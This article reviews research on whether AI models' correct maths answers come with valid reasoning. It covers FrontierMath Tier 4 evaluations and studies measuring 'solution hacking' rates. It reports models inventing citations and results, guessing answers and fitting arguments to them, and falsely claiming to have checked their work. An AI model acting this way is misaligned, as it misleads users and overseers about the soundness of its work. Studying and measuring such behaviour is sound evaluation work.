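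If the monster in row 2 is at one end, say in column 1, Turbo follows a staircase on his second attempt. He starts at the top of column 2 and alternates between one step down and one step right, which takes him to the last column and then to the bottom row. If he meets a monster on the way, he knows the rest of its row is safe. On his third attempt, he follows the staircase until he can enter that row to the left of the monster, walks left to column 1 and goes straight down. Column 1 has no other monster, so he reaches the bottom.

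Deep Think gave the answer 3 in four of its ten runs, each time with a completely incorrect argument. It always proposed going straight down two neighbouring columns, then tried to prove abstractly that some third attempt must succeed, without giving the route.

Turbo isn't guaranteed a safe route around the monsters. If he meets monsters in row 10 of column 5 and row 11 of column 6, for example, every way around them passes through at least one cell he hasn't checked, which could hold another monster. In four other runs, the model answered 2,022. A benchmark that checked only the answer would have scored the ten runs at 40%, but Epoch AI counted none of them as a solution.

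The problem was public before Deep Think's knowledge cut-off, so the model may have seen it in training. Epoch AI points out that a correct solution would show only that the model could reproduce a known result. Remembering the published answer would explain how the model reached such an unlikely number without a strategy, but the runs don't prove that this happened.

Epoch AI also tried a harder problem from the same olympiad. The task is to find the largest possible number of different values of f(r) + f(−r) for a function f that satisfies an unusual either-or condition. The answer is 2, but nine of the ten runs gave 1. In the tenth, Deep Think found a function that produces two values, which is a substantial part of the solution. But instead of proving that no function produces more than two, it made up a slightly different result and wrote that it could only assume this implied what it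 needed.

Deep Think invented support for its claims in other problems too. Paata Ivanisvili, a mathematician who worked with Epoch AI on the evaluation, gave it eight problems from his own research. In six, it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the claimed result. A reader who trusts such a citation may accept an unproven step, so Ivanisvili concluded that he would have to check every reference by hand.

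### Eleven runs on one research problem

In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki compared eleven runs of a model on a problem he had written for Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath. He doesn't name the model, but NDTV's *Deeply Impressed* identifies it as GPT-5.4. Epoch AI also reports that GPT-5.4 solved his problem in one of ten extra runs.

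The answer to the problem is a large whole number, the exact value of a sum over a family of algebraic objects. Naskręcki divides the official solution into seven steps, the last of which uses a symmetry to simplify the whole calculation. All eleven runs began similarly, with some algebra and a brute-force search of small cases, and then diverged.

Three runs extrapolated from the small cases and submitted numerical guesses that were 6.8%, 6.5% and 6.4% too high. The runs seem to have shared an error, which Naskręcki suspects was a poor estimate of how many cases satisfy the problem's conditions. Getting nearly the same number three times was therefore not good evidence that it was right. FrontierMath requires the exact number, so all three guesses failed. They would also have failed under the 5% tolerance that Ren and colleagues allow for numerical answers, but they would have passed with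 a 7% tolerance.

Two other runs answered zero. One part of the answer is zero, and from this the model wrongly concluded that nothing satisfied the conditions. The remaining six runs each submitted a program to calculate the answer, and one program was correct.

That successful run found all seven steps, so using a program doesn't make it a shortcut. Running a program for the final count is ordinary computation if the steps are justified. However, Naskręcki scores whether the model discovered each step, and a model can discover a step without proving it.

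The model could not run its code at the size the problem required, and it called its correct answer "our best guess". Naskręcki found similar hedging in all eleven runs, so it did not help identify the correct one.

A model's confidence can be just as poor a guide to whether its working is valid. In 2025, the number theorist Ken Ono watched OpenAI's o4-mini solve a problem he had set, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. The model searched the literature, tried a simpler "toy" version and then gave a correct solution, adding that it needed no citation "because the mystery number was computed by me!" Yang Hui He, another mathematician quoted in the article, said that o4-mini had mastered "proof by intimidation".

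Naskręcki produced his report with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and several of the report's averages are wrong. It scores each run out of 7, with one point for each step the model fully discovered and half a point for each partial discovery. The averages don't match the listed scores, and those scores don't match the report's table of steps.

| What the model submitted | Runs | Correct | Average score as printed | Average of the listed scores | Average recalculated from the steps |
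|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program | 6 | 1 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| A numerical guess | 3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Zero | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| All runs | 11 | 1 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

The printed figure of 3.4 for programs excludes the successful run. The report also states that runs that submitted a program scored 5.7 times as high as the others, but the listed scores give a ratio of 4, and the table of steps gives about 2.9.

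The programs still do better, but this doesn't show that writing code forces a model to reason more rigorously, as Naskręcki concludes. When a model understood more of the problem, it also had more to program, so the understanding may have come before the code.

### What problem authors said about later solutions

Models had solved only three FrontierMath Tier 4 problems when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, a news report for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, henry (2026) writes that those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models hadn't adequately justified.

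Later comments from the problem writers are more varied. Jonathan Novak, who wrote one of the five Tier 4 problems that Deep Think solved, told Epoch AI that the model's approach was identical to the one he had in mind. Another contributor believed that a formula his problem depended on had never appeared in the literature, but a model found it in slides he had written and forgotten.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* collects comments on solutions by GPT-5.2 and its predecessors. Jay Pantone, who works in analytic combinatorics, wrote two of the solved problems. The solutions to both were valid, but Pantone noted that they used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. It is unclear from his comment whether the models proved their answers by an unintended method or recognised a formula from its values.

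Ono reviewed the solution to his problem favourably overall but found its written explanation somewhat lacking in rigour. Joel Hass, who studies low-dimensional topology and geometry, received a correct answer to his problem and suggested a harder version, which GPT-5.2 Pro also solved. The harder version was a useful test because a trick that happened to suit the original wording might well have failed on it.

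One author whose problem remained unsolved thought models failed because they made a plausible assumption and didn't try to prove it. He had met the same difficulty in his own research, where he had to attempt a proof, and the truth turned out to be more subtle.

The reviewers noticed the same habit in o3-mini-high, but here the assumption was false. Anyone who reads only correct solutions will mostly see cases where an unproved assumption happened to be true, and may think the habit is safer than it is.

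Naskręcki had previously compared AI to "a very advanced calculator". After GPT-5.4 solved his problem, he told NDTV he was "deeply impressed" and called it his "personal move 37", a reference to a celebrated move that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played against Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

By September 2026, models had solved every Tier 4 problem except one, which Pantone had also written. According to henry, when GPT-6 Astra solved it, Pantone said that earlier systems had looked for numerical shortcuts but that this solution was close to his own.

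His comparison carries some weight because the same mathematician judged both the old solutions and the new one, but they were solutions to different problems. henry describes the last problem as one that models could not easily get around with a shortcut, which may be why it went unsolved for so long. If so, any model that solved it would have had to work more or less as Pantone did, and the change may be due as much to the problem as to GPT-6 Astra.

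Most of these comments are only a sentence or two long, and Epoch AI published several of them in announcements of record scores. The problems are private, so other mathematicians can't check the authors' judgements against the solutions.

### Whether the text shows how the model found the answer

A mathematician who says that a model guessed is judging from its written working, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not investigate it.

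Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2025 study in which researchers at Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, examined the reasoning traces of openly available models on benchmark mathematics problems. They found that between 30% and 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answer, and removing half of the steps hardly reduced accuracy.

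Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. The group also found that a model trained only on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid one and still gave the right solution. In 2024, researchers at New York University showed that strings of dots could work in place of readable steps.

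Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that the extra text helps the model retrieve something close to the right answer, whether or not the text describes real reasoning.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disputes such criticism and says that the company's model reasons as a human would. He argues that a widely cited set of negative results from Apple reflected a quirk in how now-obsolete models were trained. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accept that findings from small, open models may not apply to the latest commercial ones.

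A mathematician can still judge whether the written argument establishes the answer despite these doubts, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model came to write it. It is much harder to say what caused the model to give that answer. In the Turbo runs, for example, Deep Think may have remembered the number 3 and written an argument to fit it, or it may have reached 3 through the bad argument, and the text is compatible with both.

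Which text the experts read also matters. Ho and colleagues had raw traces, but Epoch AI's evaluators saw only Deep Think's finished replies. Some of those replies contained references to a hidden "thought process" and, partway through a proof, an acknowledgement that an argument from it didn't work.

OpenAI has not published raw traces from its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic follow the same policy. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that OpenAI had released the model's chain of thought, but according to the magazine, the published text was a rewritten summary that two human experts had produced with the help of another OpenAI model. Mathematicians can check the argument in such a summary, but they can't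 tell from it which steps the model originally guessed.

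## What marking the full solution shows

Researchers need more than a few experts' comments to estimate how often right answers come without sound arguments. They take problems that have a final answer, mark each whole solution as a proof, and compare the result with the answer score. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 problems correctly but gives valid proofs for only 45 of those. Some studies report the drop in score, here 15 points (from 60% to 45%), and others report the share of right answers without a valid proof, here a quarter.

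The gap also includes proofs that fail for reasons other than shortcuts.

### Olympiad shortlist problems in early 2025

Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Brains vs. Bytes* for five models that are now well out of date. They used 455 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlists, from which organisers choose each year's exam. Seven evaluators marked the solutions, and each was a former national olympiad medallist or held or was studying for a relevant PhD.

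| Model | Right final answers | Fully correct solutions among those | Smallest counts that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 63.2% | 0% | 12 right of 19, none sound |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% | 14 right of 29, 2 sound |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 0% | 7 right of 16, none sound |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% | 7 right of 20, none sound |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% | 8 right of 26, 1 sound |

The paper doesn't report how many of the problems had final answers, so the last column gives the smallest whole numbers that produce the printed percentages. The true counts could be larger, but probably not by much, because the evaluators seem to have marked only about a hundred solutions each from DeepSeek R1, o1 and o3-mini. The paper's overall results for these models can't be fractions of 455, but they fit totals of 104, 103 and 90.

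If o3-mini really had 2 sound solutions among its 14 right answers, its underlying rate of sound solutions could be anywhere from about 2% to 43%. DeepSeek R1 had none among 12, so its rate could be as high as about 26%. The study is good evidence that most of these models' right answers lacked a valid proof, but it doesn't show that o3-mini's working was better than DeepSeek R1's.

The evaluators also sorted the errors into types. "Proof by example" means drawing a general conclusion from a few cases, and "solution by trial and error" means offering guesses that happened to work without explaining why nothing else does. Both were more common in solutions that gave a final answer than in those that didn't. When there was no answer to find, models more often invented facts or proposed a method without showing that it works.

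One proof by example came from a problem about n straight walls, no two parallel and no three meeting at a point. Merlin paints one side of each wall red and the other blue. Each crossing has a door between the two opposite corners where a red side meets a blue one. The task is to find the largest number of knights Morgana can place, however Merlin paints the walls, so that no two can ever meet. The model found 2, 3 and 4 for one, two and three walls and concluded from these cases that the answer is n + 1.

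That is correct. The walls make 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions and n(n − 1)/2 doors. Each door reduces the number of groups of connected regions by at most one, so at least n + 1 groups remain, and Morgana can put a knight in each. To limit her to n + 1 knights, Merlin turns the picture so that no wall is horizontal and paints the left side of every wall red. Each door then leads from the region above a crossing to the region below it. A region has at most one lowest corner, so it has at most one door leading down. The doors can't form a loop, because the highest region in the loop would need two doors leading down. Every door therefore reduces the number of groups by exactly one, which leaves n + 1.

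The model listed the regions and doors for its three cases (2 and 0, 4 and 1, 7 and 3). Each answer is the number of regions minus the number of doors, but the model never used this to argue for the general rule.

In an example of trial and error, the task was to find every function f from integers to integers with f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b)). The model tried only functions of the form kn + c and found f(n) = 0 and f(n) = 2n + c. It dismissed all other functions on the grounds that they would lead to complicated conditions. No other solutions exist, but proving this is most of the problem. The model also left f(n) = 0 out of its final line, so an answer checker might have marked it wrong anyway.

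### Inequalities with every step checked

The IneqMath benchmark, the source of the earlier examples of assumed symmetry, turns proof problems into problems with a final answer that can be checked. For example, the model has to find the largest C for which a + b ≥ C√(ab) holds for all positive a and b, or choose the correct relation between a + b and 2√(ab), instead of proving that a + b ≥ 2√(ab). The test set has 96 problems of the first kind and 104 of the second, all newly written by olympiad medallists. Always giving the most common answer scores 18%.

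Sheng and colleagues used one language model to check the answer and four more checkers to look for particular faults in the working: conclusions drawn from a few examples, skipped steps, rounded decimals used in place of exact values, and arithmetic errors. A solution had to pass all five checks to count as sound.

| Model | Right answers out of 200 | Also sound | Share of right answers that were sound |
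|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 mini | 143 | 12 | 8% |
| o4-mini | 130 | 31 | 24% |
| o3-mini | 125 | 19 | 15% |
| o1 | 125 | 16 | 13% |
| o3 | 74 | 42 | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 | 12 | 86% |

Grok 3 mini ranks first for right answers, but o3 ranks first for sound solutions. The two lowest answer scores are probably due in large part to a limit of about 10,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per response. With a higher limit, about 31% of o3's solutions were sound, but o1's share stayed at 8% as the limit rose from 5,000 to 40,000 tokens.

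Most of the fall comes from the checker for skipped steps, which rejected 85% of all solutions, including those with wrong answers. The checker for reasoning from examples rejected about 60%. On solutions that people had marked, three of the four step checkers agreed with them at least 91% of the time. The arithmetic checker agreed only 71% of the time, but it rejected just 7% of solutions, so it can't account for much of the fall.

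### A smaller gap with human markers

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller gap for some of the same models. Thirteen judges with olympiad experience marked more than 5,000 solutions as valid or invalid proofs. One part of the collection uses 112 competition problems with final answers and includes only solutions that got the answer right. When the judges also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 8% of its answer score and o3 lost almost 30%.

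Marking errors could explain much of the 8% of Gemini's right answers whose proofs failed. Dekoninck and colleagues estimate, from how often two judges agreed on the same proof, that a single judge is wrong about 5% of the time. If judges are equally likely to fail a valid proof and to pass an invalid one, the true share of invalid proofs would be about 3% for Gemini. The same correction lowers o3's share from 30% to about 28%.

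The way the solutions were collected could inflate the share of correct answers that lack valid derivations. When a model got the answer wrong, it was run again until it got the answer right, which lets in more lucky guesses than a single attempt would.

Even in 2025, the gap between correct answers and valid proofs varied between models. On similar competition problems, one leading model justified nearly all its correct answers, while another left more than a quarter of its own unjustified. Models also improved quickly. o3-mini solved about 3% of the shortlist problems in Mahdavi and colleagues' study, and its successor o4-mini solved almost 20% of those in the Open Proof Corpus, although the two studies used different selections of problems.

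Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, marked models' solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, and the best model averaged about 30% of the marks. Most of the problems had no answer to guess, so the result is better evidence that models were weak at writing proofs than that they guess their answers, although people often cite it for the latter.

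In one case, the model QwQ correctly worked out that every even number solves problem 5 but submitted only the number 2 as its answer. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards a single final answer in a box.

### Where the gap stands in 2026

*ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 200 undergraduate problems and 45 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams. The best model, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, scored 64.5% on the first set and 48.9% on the second. An automatic grader marked the proofs. In a test on 94 other solutions, it wrongly rejected about a fifth of the valid ones, so the true scores may be somewhat higher.

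These scores don't measure the gap, because Kong and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer by guessing. They point out that models score much higher on HMMT, a competition graded on final answers. But HMMT's problems involve more elementary mathematics, and their lower difficulty could account for much of the difference in scores.

In their breakdown of GPT-5.5's 94 failed proofs, the model misread the problem or set out to prove the wrong thing in 41. Another 26 contained faulty reasoning, such as an unjustified leap or a false claim, and 12 relied on an unsupported premise or a misapplied theorem. The usual failure was therefore not a correct argument missing one justification, at least on problems with no final answer to aim for.

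*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest thing to a direct comparison for 2026 models. Its updated version has 77 research-level problems and includes results for GPT-5.4. The model first writes a proof, which the problem's author marks from 0 to 3, and then answers short follow-up questions, which a program marks. GPT-5.4 produced complete proofs for 49% of the problems and scored 75% on the follow-up questions.

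The 49% covers all 77 problems and the 75% covers only the 45 that have both kinds of score, so the 26-point difference between them is not a like-for-like comparison. The follow-up questions can also be easier than the main problem. One problem asks for a formula for N_g, the number of graphs of a certain type with three edges, where g is any whole number from 2 up. Its follow-up questions ask for N₃, N₈ and N₁₀₀₀₀, and N₃ is only 9.

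Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly calculated N₂ = 2, N₃ = 9 and N₄ = 21. It then claimed that these values implied a quadratic formula. The quadratic through them gives 119 for N₈ instead of the correct 114, and about 250 million for N₁₀₀₀₀ instead of about 111 billion. The model still earned credit for N₃.

GPT-5 also fitted a formula to computed values, but it first worked out that the formula must be a cubic whose coefficients depend on the remainder when g is divided by 6. It then identified g = 2 as an exception. The problem's author had used the same method, and GPT-5 got full marks.

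On the 45 problems with both scores, the correlation between them is 0.51, so one score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Some of the mismatch comes from the marking, since two people who marked the same proof gave it identical scores only 56% of the time. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that final answers are a useful but incomplete guide to a model's ability.

They also found that models usually made only one bad step, often by calling a key claim "well-known". Different models sometimes made the same bad step, so agreement between models is weak evidence here too.

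The gap probably also varies by subject. In *QEDBENCH*, experts passed every proof that Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about ordinary differential equations, where a standard method usually works. In other subjects, they found many well-organised, plausible proofs with a few subtle but fatal gaps.

### Whether the models were asked for a proof

A model that gives only a sketch may have a full argument that it didn't write down. Benchmarks that check only the final answer give little credit for writing more, so it would be unfair to grade the sketch by the standards of a proof and conclude that the model had no argument.

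Most of these studies avoid this problem. Sheng and colleagues asked for "clear, rigorous, and logically sound steps". Dekoninck and colleagues told models to write full solutions, Petrov and colleagues asked for detailed proofs, and Kong and colleagues required step-by-step proofs. Schmitt and colleagues asked for the proof before the short answers.

The objection is strongest against *Brains vs. Bytes*. Mahdavi and colleagues print the prompts they used for automatic grading but not the one they used to get the solutions. They also read the reasoning traces of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini and suggest that phrases such as "it is easy to show that" often appeared because the model had difficulty selecting which calculations to include in its reply. In those cases, part of the missing argument may have been in the trace.

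But a fuller write-up can help only if the missing steps are true. It could not have justified Gemini 2.5 Pro's quadratic formula, for example. In Mahdavi and colleagues' study, invented facts were the most common type of error for four of the five models. Missing detail doesn't explain those errors, though it could explain some of the solutions that gave a few cases and then a general rule. Such solutions were more common on problems with final answers.

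Even with a clear request for a proof, markers can disagree about how much detail is enough. On the graph-counting problem, Grok-4 submitted a very brief sketch with a formula that still contained a long sum, and got 2 out of 3. Its answer was nearly complete, but a strict pass-or-fail marker would have failed it.

Asking for a proof may also lead a model to look for an argument it would otherwise have skipped, so unjustified answers could be more common on benchmarks that require only a final answer.

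## How often shortcuts occur on hard benchmarks

Ren and colleagues at Alibaba measured shortcuts under ordinary benchmark conditions. They asked models to solve each problem step by step, show their reasoning and state a final answer, and did not mention proofs or shortcuts in the prompt. A panel of judges then assessed how the model had reached each answer.

### What counts as a hack

Solution hacking, as defined earlier, means reaching a correct answer by a shortcut that replaces the step being tested. The full definition adds that the shortcut must fall outside the methods that experts accept for the problem, and that the working must fail to establish the answer. Three questions put this into practice:

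1. Does the shortcut replace a step that the author wanted to test? Guessing a minor value along the way doesn't count.
2. Does it bypass the skill, or is it just an unexpected way of using it?
3. Does the working establish the answer, or only show that one candidate fits some of the conditions?

Ren and colleagues sort hacks into five strategies and a residual category. The shares below are for 405 mathematics solutions that the judges flagged.

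| Category | What the model does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Formula guessing | Assumes the form of a formula, then fits or checks its constants | 44.0% |
| Answer guessing | Proposes a plausible answer and checks only that it fits | 24.7% |
| Numerical search | Homes in on a value by repeated calculation | 9.1% |
| Pattern guessing | Extends a rule from a few cases | 8.4% |
| Enumeration | Tries candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | 7.2% |
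| Other | For example, drops a condition and solves an easier problem | 6.7% |

These shares are rough. Experts and an early version of the automatic judge agreed on the category for only 48% of the 67 solutions they both flagged. Experts put six of the 67 under pattern guessing, the category closest to small-case extrapolation, but the judge put only two there, so the 8.4% share may be too low.

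### The six consecutive primes

In one example of pattern guessing, the model had to find a closed form for a sequence that starts 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and has 16 as its tenth term. It guessed that the nth term is n times the golden ratio (about 1.618), rounded down. This formula fits all seven given values, but so does any other multiplier from 1.6 up to, but not including, 5/3. The working doesn't rule out the other multipliers, so the solution fails the third question.

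The main mathematical example that Ren and colleagues give is a search for six consecutive primes with a given product. The sixth root of the product is about 200,162.3, and the model tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200. That range contains seven primes: 200,131, 200,153, 200,159, 200,171, 200,177, 200,183 and 200,191. This leaves only two runs of six to try. The first averages 200,162.3, which matches the sixth root, and the second averages 200,172.3.

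Unique factorisation makes the match conclusive. The primality tests also show that no prime is missing between the first and the last, so by the third question this solution isn't a hack.

Ren and colleagues object that the search replaced "the intended number-theoretic derivation", but they don't say what that derivation was. Also, under their own definition, a solution is a hack only if it doesn't establish the answer.

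The label therefore covers both unjustified answers and some answers that were proved by unintended methods. Nobody has counted the proved ones. They are most likely to occur in the numerical search and enumeration categories, which together make up about 16% of the flagged mathematics solutions, so they probably don't account for most of the total.

### How experts checked the judges

To test how reliable automatic judges are, Ren and colleagues collected 300 solutions by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, split almost equally between mathematics, physics and chemistry. An early automatic judge had flagged 107 of them and passed 193. Twenty-one experts with PhDs then labelled the solutions without seeing those verdicts. Only one expert labelled each solution, though the experts later reviewed their own labels.

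The experts classified 35.2% of the solutions as hacks, with 45.9% in mathematics, 33.0% in chemistry and 26.5% in physics. These percentages don't estimate how common hacks are, because the researchers deliberately included many flagged solutions. In mathematics, about half the sampled solutions had been flagged.

The final panel is the same three models, Gemini, Claude and GPT-5.2, and it flags a solution when at least two of them label it a hack. The judges see the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. No model judges its own solutions, so the panel flags a member's solution only when both other members label it a hack.

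The published percentages correspond to these counts for the 293 solutions in the comparison:

| | Panel flagged | Panel passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts said hack | 63 | 40 | 103 |
| Experts said clean | 32 | 158 | 190 |

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of solutions, a modest improvement over the 65% that a judge would have reached by passing everything. It found 61.2% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean solutions. It did best in mathematics, where it found 76% of the hacks, and worst in chemistry, where it found 44%.

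Judges tend to miss a shortcut when noticing it requires redoing the work. One model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, although the number equals 23² × 1,867. The early automatic judge accepted the claim, and the expert found the error by doing the arithmetic.

Panel members wrote all 300 of these solutions, so the error rates apply only when there are two judges and both must agree. For the eight other models in the main study, all three judges assess each solution, but a flag still requires only two votes. The third judge can add correct and incorrect flags but cannot remove any. The panel's error rates for those eight models are unknown.

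### Rates by difficulty

The main results cover 3,528 solutions by eleven models to problems of medium and high difficulty. The figure for easy problems comes from a separate set of 603 solutions. All percentages in this table include wrong answers.

| Difficulty | Source of problems | All subjects | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | SciBench (textbook problems) and the two lowest levels of MATH-500 | 2.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
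| Medium | IMO-Bench, PHYBench and SciOlympiad | 28.3% | 38.3% | 15.9% | 32.5% |
| Hard | Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert-level questions | 37.4% | 41.3% | 26.9% | 39.4% |

In mathematics, almost all of the increase occurs between the easy problems and the olympiad problems. HLE adds only three percentage points, although its problems cover a much wider range of mathematics.

Weaker models raise the pooled rates. When Ren and colleagues kept only the strongest current model from each family, the rate fell to 16.1% on medium problems and 26.3% on hard ones. These lower figures still rise with difficulty, but they describe leading models better than the pooled rates do.

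### Rates by model and the adjusted score

The panel flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of each model's correct answers across the medium and hard problems in all three subjects.

Ren and colleagues also report derivation-adjusted accuracy, which gives credit only for correct answers that were not flagged. GPT-5.5, for example, answered 48.1% of the problems correctly, but the panel flagged 21.0% of those answers, so its adjusted accuracy was 38.0%.

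| Model | Right answers | Flagged, of all attempts | Flagged, of right answers | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 22.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
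| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 20.5% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 35.7% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

The adjustment changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 has the most right answers, but Kimi-K3 has the highest adjusted score.

The lowest and highest rates, Gemini's 8.2% and GPT-4.1's 44.1%, call for some caution. Gemini is on the panel, so only the other two judges assessed its work, and both had to agree to flag a solution. Kimi-K3's 11.0% is the lowest rate among the models that all three judges assessed. GPT-4.1 got only about 34 answers right, and the panel flagged 15 of them, so its underlying rate could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%.

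The adjusted score doesn't measure the share of problems with a valid derivation, because it excludes any proof that the panel flags for using an unintended method and includes right answers whose working contains an ordinary mistake in a necessary step.

The three panel members answered 52.8% of the mathematics problems correctly, but their adjusted score was 41.8%, so the panel flagged about 21% of their right answers as hacks. The same calculation gives 16% for chemistry and 5% for physics. Hacks in physics often rely on a formula that the model asserts without deriving, and these formulas are usually wrong, so few such hacks reach the right answer.

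Weaker models also take shortcuts more often when they get stuck. Excluding correct solutions that weren't flagged, the panel flagged 64% of GPT-4.1's attempts and 24% of Gemini's. GPT-4.1's shortcuts seldom led to a right answer, but Claude Opus 4.7's flagged solutions were right about 43% of the time, compared with about 42% for its unflagged ones. The correctness of this model's answers is therefore not evidence of whether it took a shortcut.

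### Changes between versions

Ren and colleagues also compared successive versions of three model families on 289 shared problems. For each family, one judge from outside it assessed every version. The resulting rates again include wrong answers.

| Family | Versions, oldest to newest | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5.1, 5.2, 5.4 | 49.5%, 39.1%, 37.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.5, 3, 3.1 | 20.7%, 14.9%, 13.4% |
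| Claude Opus | 4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 50.3%, 43.2%, 20.4%, 35.2% |

The rates cannot be compared between families because some judges are much stricter than others. In the same sample of 300 solutions, GPT-5.2 flagged 46.4% and Gemini flagged 26.4%.

The same judge grades every model in a family, but the latest declines are only about six solutions for GPT and about four for Gemini. The increase from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 is about 43 solutions, and it appeared with every judge the researchers tried.

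That increase did not inflate Opus 4.8's score, because the additional shortcuts all ended in wrong answers. In the main results, right answers that the panel flagged make up about 8% of its attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.7.

### Which answers invite shortcuts

Difficulty doesn't explain all the differences between benchmarks. The flagged share was 16% on PHYBench and 42% on the mathematics part of HLE, although PHYBench is one of the hardest benchmarks in the study. Many PHYBench answers are symbolic formulas, which are harder to guess and check than a whole number or the name of a compound. Ren and colleagues treat this as a possible explanation, since the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

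Numerical search, enumeration and pattern guessing make up about a quarter of the shortcuts in mathematics, but no more than 7% in physics or chemistry, where a model can seldom check a candidate answer as easily.

### Whether the rates are lower bounds

Ren and colleagues describe all their rates as lower bounds because the panel missed 40 hacks in the labelled sample and wrongly flagged only 32 clean solutions. But the balance between these errors depends on how common hacks are. When hacks are rare, the panel has few to miss and many clean solutions to flag by mistake, so the measured rate could be too high.

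*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. For this panel, the reported rate is 61% of the true rate plus 17% of the share of clean solutions. Suppose 100 of 1,000 solutions are hacks. The panel flags 61 of them and about 152 of the 900 clean solutions, so the reported rate is 21% when the true rate is 10%. If half the solutions are hacks, the reported rate is 39%. The two errors cancel when the true rate is about 30%; the reported rate is too high below that point and too low above it.

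Correcting for these error rates would change the 37.4% reported on HLE to about 46%, and the 28.3% on medium problems to about 26%. The 2.2% on easy problems can't be corrected this way, because a panel that wrongly flags 17% of clean solutions would report about 17% even if there were no hacks. The panel must therefore make far fewer false alarms on easy problems than it did in the labelled sample.

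The sampling method could explain part of this. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), on a similar problem in content moderation, warns that error rates from a convenient validation set can mislead when the judge's errors are related to how risky an item looks. Here, the sample contains too many clean solutions that look suspicious, which raises the measured false-alarm rate. It also contains too few of the hacks that the early judge missed, which makes the panel look better at finding hacks than it is. Correcting for both would strengthen the case that the rates on hard problems are too low.

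Ren and colleagues correct the early judge's rate for its errors, using the three panel members' solutions. For each subject, they combine the share of flagged solutions and the share of passed solutions that experts judged to be hacks. The estimated rate rises from 31% to 37% in mathematics, from 13% to 22% in physics and from 21% to 38% in chemistry. Their published figures for each subject as a whole give smaller increases, to about 33% in mathematics, 21% in physics and 33% in chemistry.

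This is better evidence than the totals of 40 and 32, but it is weak for mathematics. The experts found seven hacks among 50 mathematics solutions that the judge had passed, which is consistent with a true share of hacks among passed solutions from about 7% to 26%. If the share were 7%, the corrected rate would be about 29%, slightly below the uncorrected 31%.

There is no good reason to call the reported rate on easy problems a lower bound, because false alarms could outnumber missed hacks. The panel flagged 13 of the 603 solutions, or about 2.2%. If only six solutions were hacks and the panel found four of them, the other nine flags would be false alarms, and the true rate would be 1%.

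Even where the panel does undercount hacks, its rate isn't necessarily a lower bound on unjustified answers, since some hacks prove their answers.

### Other estimates

*Right Is Not Enough* (2025) found a much higher rate of unsound reasoning in olympiad mathematics. Human markers checked the reasoning behind 117 correct answers and judged it sound in only 58 (49.6%). The olympiad problems came from three sources, and none of the 13 correct answers from one source had sound reasoning. Without that source, the share with sound reasoning rises to about 56%.

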